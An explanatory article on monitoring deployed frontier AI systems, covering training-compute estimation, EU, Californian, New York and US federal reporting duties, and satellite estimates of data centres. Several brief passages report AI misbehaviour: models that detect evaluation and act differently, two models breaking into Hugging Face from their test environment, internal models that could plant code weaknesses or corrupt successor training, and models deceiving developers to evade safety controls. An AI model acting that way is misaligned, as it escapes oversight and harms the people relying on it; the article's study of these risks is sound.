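# Continuous monitoring of compute use and capabilities in deployed frontier AI systems

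## What does monitoring a deployed frontier AI system involve?

Monitoring a deployed frontier AI system means measuring how much computing power it uses, what it can do and where it runs, and repeating those measurements for as long as anyone uses the system. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level of capability. Regulators and independent assessors need the measurements to judge whether a system still matches what its developer claimed at release, but they mostly have to get them from the developer.

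Monitoring deployed AI systems is a new practice, and its terms are not yet settled. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for AI testing and standards, held three workshops on the subject and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on both and defines monitoring as any type of measurement that takes place once a system is in "at least partial working operation". It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, how exposed it is to attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society more widely. Training compute is not among the six, but became part of the subject through regulation, where it helps determine which models fall under the strictest rules.

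### Who holds the data

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The developer's own logs contain the fullest record of it. A cloud company that rents out the chips can roughly estimate it from how many chips ran and for how long. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list a compute provider's ability to verify usage without disclosing proprietary details as one advantage of using compute as a regulatory measure. This advantage is smaller when the developer owns its data centres, because no other company then has a record of usage.

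Capability data come from tests, and the results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and running time that an evaluator gives a model to bring out what it can do. Developers run most of these tests themselves, and outside evaluators run some, usually with access that the developer grants. *Updates* (2026), a running list of posts by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes summaries of its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

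Deployment is harder to monitor as a whole because the information may be split among several companies. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide post-deployment information into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers who builds on a model and how heavily they use it, including total volume, usage by sector or region, and minutes of downtime. The model host, the company whose servers run the model, usually has this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product, such as screening CVs or using it as a therapist, and how often the product lets the model use tools such as a web browser. The application's developer usually has this information. Impact and incident information covers the effects on people and society. Stein and colleagues expect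 observing these effects through surveys, economic indicators and incident reports to work better than asking companies about them.

One company can fill every role. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application, so it receives all the usage data. The roles can also be split between companies. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but the model ran on Microsoft's servers. Duolingo built a product on GPT-4 and receives its own users' data. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run a copy on private hardware, where no host keeps a log.

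Incident and vulnerability records correct all these measurements. An incident record documents something that went wrong. The law requires developers to report serious incidents, though the definition differs by jurisdiction. A vulnerability record documents a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not it has caused harm. The developer is often the first to know of an incident, and a regulator may hear of it late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Outsiders find many vulnerabilities but don't always know where to report them. One participant in CAISI's workshops said it was "unclear still" where to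 report model behaviour, as opposed to traditional security vulnerabilities.

### Training compute and the formula C = 6ND

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. It is easily confused with chip speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second; a week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

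For language models a shortcut needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For every token, a forward pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

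C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and below the 10²⁶ FLOP in California's law on frontier developers. As of April, tens of models were about to cross the EU threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. Twenty thousand A100s at 40% of peak would need about twelve weeks to perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, accepts either method as long as the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. In this example, a 30% margin gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is entirely above the EU threshold.

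It is less clear whether developers can always meet the 30% error margin. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of continually trained models, describes both of the Commission's methods and estimates the larger model's compute at roughly 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP over 88,000 GPU-hours. That total uses utilisation values measured on the smaller model. Assuming a flat 30% utilisation would have given a figure about 2.2 times lower. The difference did not affect whether the rules applied, since both figures are far below 10²⁵, but for a model near that threshold it would.

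Many current models are mixtures of experts, which pass each token through only part of the network. For these models, N in the 6ND formula has to be the number of active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared this version of the formula with a fuller count of operations and found the ratio between the two close to one at every level of sparsity, and closer still for larger models. The approximation is therefore sound, but it requires knowing the active count. If the 200-billion-parameter model above activated a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an outsider who knew only its total size would overestimate it tenfold.

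Compute estimates also depend on which training stages they count. *Limite 1B* (2026), which plots several small models using the 6ND formula, calls its figures "an estimate, not a measured total." It leaves reinforcement learning out of its own model's count, and the training stages included in the other models' figures vary. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training reinforces the better ones, which takes more compute per token than the formula allows for. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to generate each token, another for a reference model to evaluate it, and the usual training compute. At 2 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for ordinary training.

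Under the Commission's rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic training data, keeps the best ten and doesn't publish the data, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety evaluations and failed experiments doesn't count. The compute used to train a parent model also doesn't count toward the total for a smaller model distilled from it, so the smaller model can gain considerable ability from the parent while its total stays low.

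Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial training run. They argue that the known statistical relation between compute and performance holds for pre-training, and that re-measuring a model each time someone fine-tunes it would be impractical. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Their argument was fair in 2024 but looks weaker now that developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

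### Why a test at release goes out of date

A capability test can become outdated much sooner than a count of training compute, which stays correct until the developer trains the model further. The test measures one version of a model, in one set-up, for the uses the tester thought of.

The developer may change the model itself. Legal duties under the Commission's guidelines cover a model throughout its lifecycle, but a test result applies only to the version tested. Participants in CAISI's workshops complained about vendors' rapid releases and about new features appearing in products they already used. Any such change can cause drift, which is a change in a deployed system's behaviour after assessment, and the operator sometimes gets no notice.

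A deployed system can also change while its model stays the same. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything around them, such as the interface and calls to other software, though they note that the field has no common distinction. Adding a tool changes the system but not the model, and Stein and colleagues warn that the resulting gain in capability can be unpredictable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about prompting and downstream software, and give it as one reason they consider methods for anticipating misuse immature.

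More inference compute, the FLOP used to run a model after training, has the same effect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. If the example model works ten times as long on each problem, it may solve problems it failed to solve at release, even though its training compute is still 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

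Fine-tuning can increase a model's capability far more than it increases the recorded compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements, including fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. For the example model, that is equivalent to 9 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper end is well above California's threshold, though the recorded figure might have risen by 1%. Customers often do the fine-tuning, and the law may not treat them as responsible for a new model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the EU guidelines' indicative test for whether a modifier becomes a provider is whether it used more than a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning that uses 1% falls far below that.

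New users can create risks even when nothing technical has changed. If many employers start screening CVs with the same few systems, one bias can affect a whole labour market, and testing the model in isolation would not reveal this. Some tests are also unreliable when they are run. Rao and colleagues point to models that give different answers to the same input, and to models that detect when they are being evaluated and so may behave differently in ordinary use.

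### Use inside the company

Checks tied to release also start too late, because internal deployment can begin well before launch. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can use it. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A model used this way may write research code, generate training data or evaluate other models. If it were misaligned or compromised, it could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data before any release test took place.

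Outsiders have very little information about models that are used only inside the company that developed them. In Stein and colleagues' scheme, the information about a system is held by its hosts, application developers and the people it affects. For a purely internal model, the developer is both the host and the application developer, and the people first affected are its own staff.

Earlier writers confined the term to models available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues instead define it by the tasks a model performs, since a model sold to the public may also be doing sensitive work at the lab that built it. They found that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both touch on internal use without specifying what information about it developers should disclose. Their list of what to disclose includes the share of internal computing that goes to these models, how long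 the models work without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They suggest updating benchmark scores every 90 days or at each major internal update, whichever comes sooner.

Publishing such figures could expose a developer's strategy, and a visible shift of compute towards internal research might push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only normalised summaries and giving the details to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements. I expect this would address most of the commercial concern, but the public would depend on what regulators do with the details.

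### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring that can correct itself runs in a loop. The 200-billion-parameter model can serve as the example again.

1. **Baseline claim.** The developer makes a claim specific enough to turn out false, for instance that the model cannot break into a defended company network without human help.
2. **Conditions.** The developer lists what the claim rests on: this version of the weights, these tools, this ceiling on inference compute, these safeguards, these customers. Without the list, nobody can tell later which changes matter.
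3. **Re-check.** An evaluator repeats the assessment on a schedule, or sooner if an event breaks one of the conditions, such as a new tool, a round of fine-tuning or a reported intrusion.
4. **Comparison.** The evaluator sets the new result beside records that the developer did not produce, such as a cloud company's chip-hours, customers' incident reports or flaws that outside researchers have documented.
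5. **Correction.** The developer narrows the claim, strengthens a safeguard, restricts the deployment or withdraws the model. The corrected claim becomes the next baseline.

Parts of this loop already exist, including the repeated check and the outside reviewer. METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, and reviewed the same section of the August report in November. The comparison is harder to get right. For an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk, Charnock and colleagues describe METR as working from internal materials that Anthropic shared and from the company's answers to its questions. This is much better evidence than a press release, but it still comes from the developer.

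Correction may be the least developed step. Another participant in CAISI's workshops found it unclear what the plan was after monitoring detected an anomaly. Experience in other industries suggests that correction matters a lot. Stein and colleagues report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it connects to standard corrective actions, and that the US Food and Drug Administration can act on its monitoring of a drug with a new warning label or, in extreme cases, removal from the market.

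### Monitoring by the developer and monitoring of the developer

"Monitoring" covers two activities with different purposes. A developer monitors its own models and customers. It scans logs for misuse, refuses requests, closes accounts and watches what its agents do on internal machines. Regulators and independent assessors monitor the developer, partly by checking whether it does those things and whether they work.

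The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August; Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.) Some of the requests concerned how providers monitor their models after release. A written answer can establish that a monitoring system exists, but someone has to attack the system to find out whether it catches anything. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, with results published in March 2026. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system, with results published in October. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

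Figures that developers publish from their own monitoring need the same caution. Stein and colleagues propose that governments request misuse statistics, such as the number of declined requests and closed accounts, but add that requiring companies to report them may give companies a reason to detect less misuse. A fall in closed accounts could therefore mean fewer abusers or a less thorough search.

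## What must developers report, and when?

The AI Office's first requests for information added to developers' existing duties. Most of those duties, in Europe and the United States, arise from an event, such as a model crossing a compute threshold or a serious incident, and a few recur on a schedule. None requires developers to report regularly how much compute a deployed model uses.

### When a model falls under the EU's strictest rules

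The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is the company that puts a model on the EU market, usually its developer. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will.

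Developers must therefore usually give notice long before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate training compute before they start a large run. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example can calculate its total of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as soon as it settles on 15 trillion training tokens. If it had planned only 8 trillion, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer would not have to give notice. If it later decided to continue to 15 trillion, the two weeks would start with that decision.

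The notification must show that the model meets the condition, so it normally includes a compute figure, which the provider reports only once. Providers send the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform the European Commission uses for these documents. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission disagrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. The threshold may change, since the Commission says it is under review. Tens of models were close to the threshold in April, so raising it would spare many providers these duties.

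### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers general-purpose models of any size. The provider must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep the documentation up to date but has to give it to the AI Office only on request.

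Releasing a model under an open licence can remove some documentation duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't specify how often the provider must repeat an evaluation or how many days it has to report an incident.

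Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, a company may have to provide full documentation for its newest model but none for an older one it still sells.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the intervals and deadlines that Article 55 lacks. Independent experts drafted it, and providers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

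Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model and its evaluations and explains why the developer considers the remaining systemic risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more inference compute, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed model.

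This rule covers changes that a training-compute threshold misses. If the example model's developer let the model work ten times as long on each problem, the developer would have to consider whether its report was still valid.

A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The first exception is awkward because the developer decides whether anything has changed, and may need a new evaluation to find out. The Code partly addresses this by requiring lighter evaluations between the full ones. The developer chooses what triggers them, such as a period of time, an amount of training or inference compute, or wider user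 access.

After release, signatories must gather information that could show the risks are no longer acceptable. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find flaws, searches of public forums for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, with some exceptions. Signatories choose their own methods, so two could both comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

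The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to send a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. It has ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

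These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may report an incident long after it happens without missing a deadline. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

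### What the Commission can do if a report falls short

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where those dialogues aren't enough.

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. *Article 91*, in the consolidated text on the Commission's website, lets it ask for the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. This seems broad enough to cover inference compute, if the Commission can explain why it needs the figure. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's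 lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they submit.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Under an implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), its access may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and alter the system while it runs. This access can exceed what the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which should make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for a known test.

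Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases the implementing regulation permits interim measures on prima facie evidence, before formal proceedings begin.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the substantive rules, withholding information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

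### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office used Article 91 for the first time within a month, almost certainly on 24 August. That date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers and dealt with the AI Office on their behalf. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August, quoting Virkkunen. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post she published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

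One of the two sets of questions concerned safety and security, and Virkkunen confirmed that it went to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how these companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. None of the published accounts mentions a question about compute.

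The other set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Some later coverage combines the two sets, which makes it seem that more than 30 companies had to explain their safety measures. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

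Sources differ on when a provider could be fined for ignoring the Commission's request, which Mätzler reports was titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under the part of the AI Act that deals with certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, does not treat simple requests differently and states that the provider "shall supply" the information. Mondaq concludes that a provider could be fined for ignoring a request. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before a fine became possible. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

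The difference has not mattered so far, because the companies answered. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. ECO reported on 9 November that the AI Office was still analysing the replies and had sent both companies further questions about particular incidents. Virkkunen did not indicate publicly what the replies contained.

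### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places more duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

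The statute counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training would cross the threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total determines who must report, but the reports are about risk and don't have to include it.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

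SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This is one of the few reporting duties anywhere that recur on a regular schedule. However, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, which weakens the requirement. The statute also does not specify how often developers must carry out the assessments or what a summary must include.

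Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Only large developers face this penalty, though smaller ones must also report incidents.

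The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk and cases where loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

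*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act. The comparison found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. The EU's Code does treat a near miss as a possible reason to update a Model Report, so the AI Office may learn of some near misses that way.

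New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to a survey of US rules by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Unlike the other state duties, these audits would require someone other than the developer to examine the evidence.

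### The US federal position

The federal government required some AI developers to report to it for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require information from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report on their training activities, how they protected their model weights, and the results of adversarial tests.

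The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of that size is equivalent to about 320,000 A100 chips and, at its theoretical peak, would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The government would therefore have learned who could train a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold, whether or not they had started.

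In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this reporting quarterly. Companies would notify the department of any qualifying training run or cluster that they had or planned within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Neither the order nor the proposal required a running total of inference compute, but the proposal came closer to regular compute reporting than any current US rule does.

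Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directs a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that participation is voluntary and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. She also doubts that companies feel free to refuse. In the weeks after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Even if every developer takes part, the framework does not cover the much longer period of use after release.

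Congress is considering several bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would introduce transparency rules, independent audits and security testing, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Tam reports that none of the federal proposals had become law as of November 2026.

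### Which duties recur

The table sets out the main duties, including New York's from January 2027. Illinois's audits would add another annual duty in 2028.

| Duty | Trigger | Frequency or deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notify a systemic-risk model (Article 52) | Training compute passes, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP | Once, within two weeks | Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
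| EU: technical documentation (Article 53) | Model goes on the market | Kept current, supplied on request | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: update the Model Report (Code of Practice) | Risk case no longer holds, or six months pass | As needed; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office | None under the Code itself; the Act's fines apply to breaches of Article 55 |
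| EU: report a serious incident (Article 55 and Code) | Developer learns of its model's involvement | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: answer a request for information (Article 91) | Commission asks | Deadline in the request | Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California: publish risk assessment results | New or substantially modified model | Each release | Public | $1 million per violation |
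| California: summarise risk from internal use | Large developer has assessed that risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| California: report a critical safety incident | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
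| New York: report a safety incident | Developer determines that one occurred | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal: early access to a model | Planned release | Up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | None (voluntary) |

Only two of these duties have a fixed interval, the EU's six-monthly Model Report and California's quarterly summary, and both let the developer depart from it in some circumstances. A release, a change, an incident or a question from the regulator triggers the others. This works well for incidents, which somebody usually notices, but badly for gradual drift, because no single event prompts the developer to report it.

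Requirements to report compute figures are even rarer. The EU requires developers to report training compute in both the notification and the technical documentation. The closest figure for compute used after training is in the form that accompanies the Code's Transparency chapter, where developers enter the compute a model needs for a benchmark task, such as generating a set number of tokens. For the example model, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. To calculate a monthly total from this figure, the AI Office would also need to know how many tokens the model generated that month, which the form doesn't cover.

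### Objections about burden and confidentiality

Developers object that the rules cost too much and go too far. When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures beyond the AI Act's scope. The reporting duties also overlap. From January 2027, a company whose model weights were stolen in an attack that injured someone could owe a report to New York within 72 hours, to the AI Office within five days and to California within 15 days, each under a different definition of an incident.

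Supporters can answer that few companies are affected and that these are among the richest in the industry. California and New York reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Much of the required material also describes work that a careful developer would do anyway. Schwab and colleagues discuss another argument, that compliance is cheap because a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. They also discuss the opposing view, that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and so affect every market where a signatory sells it. If that is correct, compliance costs more than the paperwork, but customers outside Europe also benefit. Under either view, the case for a common incident form with a single set of definitions seems strong, since overlapping requirements take up developers' time and give regulators no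 new information.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve, because a detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help someone trying to steal them, and a record of its compute could reveal its plans to competitors. According to Bertuzzi, an AI Office official said in March 2026, before enforcement began, that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The larger providers were also hesitant to share the summary of training data that the law requires them to publish.

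The laws protect sensitive information mostly by limiting who can read the reports. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from public-records requests. It also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. In the EU, independent experts who evaluate a model must protect what they see, and the Commission must consider their information security before appointing them. Once the Commission has sent a company preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the company's outside advisers can normally read the unredacted file on request, but its own employees cannot.

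The Commission's power to switch off a provider's logs is harder to defend on these grounds. Those logs may help the provider detect theft of its weights, so turning them off to keep a test secret could make the model less secure during the test. The implementing regulation allows this only where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A separate log, kept by someone both sides trust, might protect both the test's secrecy and the model's security.

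The reporting rules can be public even if individual reports are secret. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the US government has for decades published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, while classifying its assessment methods. She proposes that the government do the same for frontier models by publishing its criteria for which models it reviews, along with annual statistics on how many it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

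## How much compute can outsiders see?

Even without these reports, outsiders can estimate how much computing power a large data centre has from satellite images, local permits and company accounts. These contain evidence of the land, cooling equipment, power supply and tens of thousands of chips that such a site needs. Working out who uses the computing power, and for what, is much harder.

### From satellite images to chips

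Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes what is probably the most thorough public effort of this kind. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Together, cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

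The cooling equipment is the most informative, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Images of one building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

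Some estimates are badly wrong at first. Epoch AI's model gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Where they could compare the model's results with other evidence, the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. They had tuned the model partly on those cases, so this range may overstate its accuracy. More broadly, they estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW would usually have between 71 and 140 MW.

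Permits help narrow the range. Backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity, though some sites have much less backup power than they use at their peak. Permits also describe plans, which can change, while images show what is on the site. Epoch AI's six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, put the total power of each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its readings harder for others to repeat.

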